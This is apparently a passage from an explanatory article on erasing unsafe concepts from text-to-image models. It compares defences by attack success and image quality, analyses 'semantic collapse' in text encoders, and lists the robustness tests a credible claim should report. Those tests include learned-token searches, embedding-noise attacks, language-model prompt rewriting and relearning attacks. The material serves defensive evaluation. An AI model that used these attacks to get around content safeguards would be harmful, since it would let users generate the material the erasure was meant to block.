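| STEREO | 2.5 | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| DES | 1.0 | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4 | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| SAGE | 1.2 | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES scores slightly better than the original model on FID but 4.7 points worse on TIFA, where its score on questions about food falls from 84.1% to 71.1%. STEREO is one of the few defences that withstand learned tokens, but when a prompt includes two objects, it generates both in only 17.2% of cases, compared with 34.9% for the original model.

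Yousaf and colleagues trace the losses in retrained text encoders to what they call semantic collapse. Training pulls the encodings of harmless prompts closer together and changes which prompts are neighbours. They measure the spread of $B$ encodings, each scaled to length 1, as

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average encoding. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn to about 72%. Within DES, the categories whose encodings shrank most also tended to lose most on TIFA, and food was at the bottom on both measures.

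An experiment supports the idea that the shrinkage causes the losses, which a correlation across a few methods and categories cannot establish. The team's method, SAGE, adds two terms to DES's training. One penalises any loss of spread, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The first term alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. The second alone raised it to 76.0, almost the original level, though the average ASR rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. SAGE uses both terms, and its ASR falls between those of the single-term versions.

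Collapse in the text encoder can't explain every loss in image quality, because MACE edits the denoiser and still scored only 62.6 on TIFA. TIFA scores also depend on answers from a vision-language model, which can make mistakes. The attack success rates here were measured with typed prompts, so they don't show whether SAGE, which produces better images, also withstands learned tokens.

The study did not include TEA, but TEA also preserves each harmless prompt separately, which Yousaf and colleagues say lets the relationships between prompts drift. TEA could therefore have a similar hidden loss despite its good FID.

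### What a credible claim would report

A developer who claims that an erased model withstands embedding attacks should report at least these tests:

- **A fresh learned-token search on the defended model.** It should use several starting points and enough steps that further searching no longer helps. The same search should also work on the undefended model, since an attack that usually fails there cannot show that a defence works.
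- **A fresh search for noise in the prompt encoding.** This should include a version without a bound. If the defence retrains the text encoder and the weights are public, the developer should also put the original encoder back and report what happens.
- **Typed attacks searched afresh.** At least one should use a language model to rewrite prompts. A control with random rewrites and the same number of tries would show how much the search adds.
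- **A relearning attack, if the weights are public.** An attacker who can download a model can also retrain it.
- **The full recipe for each ASR.** This means the prompts, the search steps, the images per prompt, the detector and its threshold, with human labels for a sample of the images. The number of cases matters as well. With no successes in 50 independent cases, a true rate of nearly 6% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.
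- **What the failed attacks produced.** The developer should say how many of those images were coherent and still showed the rest of the requested scene.
- **Detailed tests of ordinary use.** FID and CLIP score need a benchmark such as TIFA or GenEval beside them, with separate results for concepts close to the erased one.

Developers of a service that accepts only typed text can skip the learned-token, noise and relearning tests if they claim only that the service withstands typed prompts. All of these tests apply to a model with published weights.
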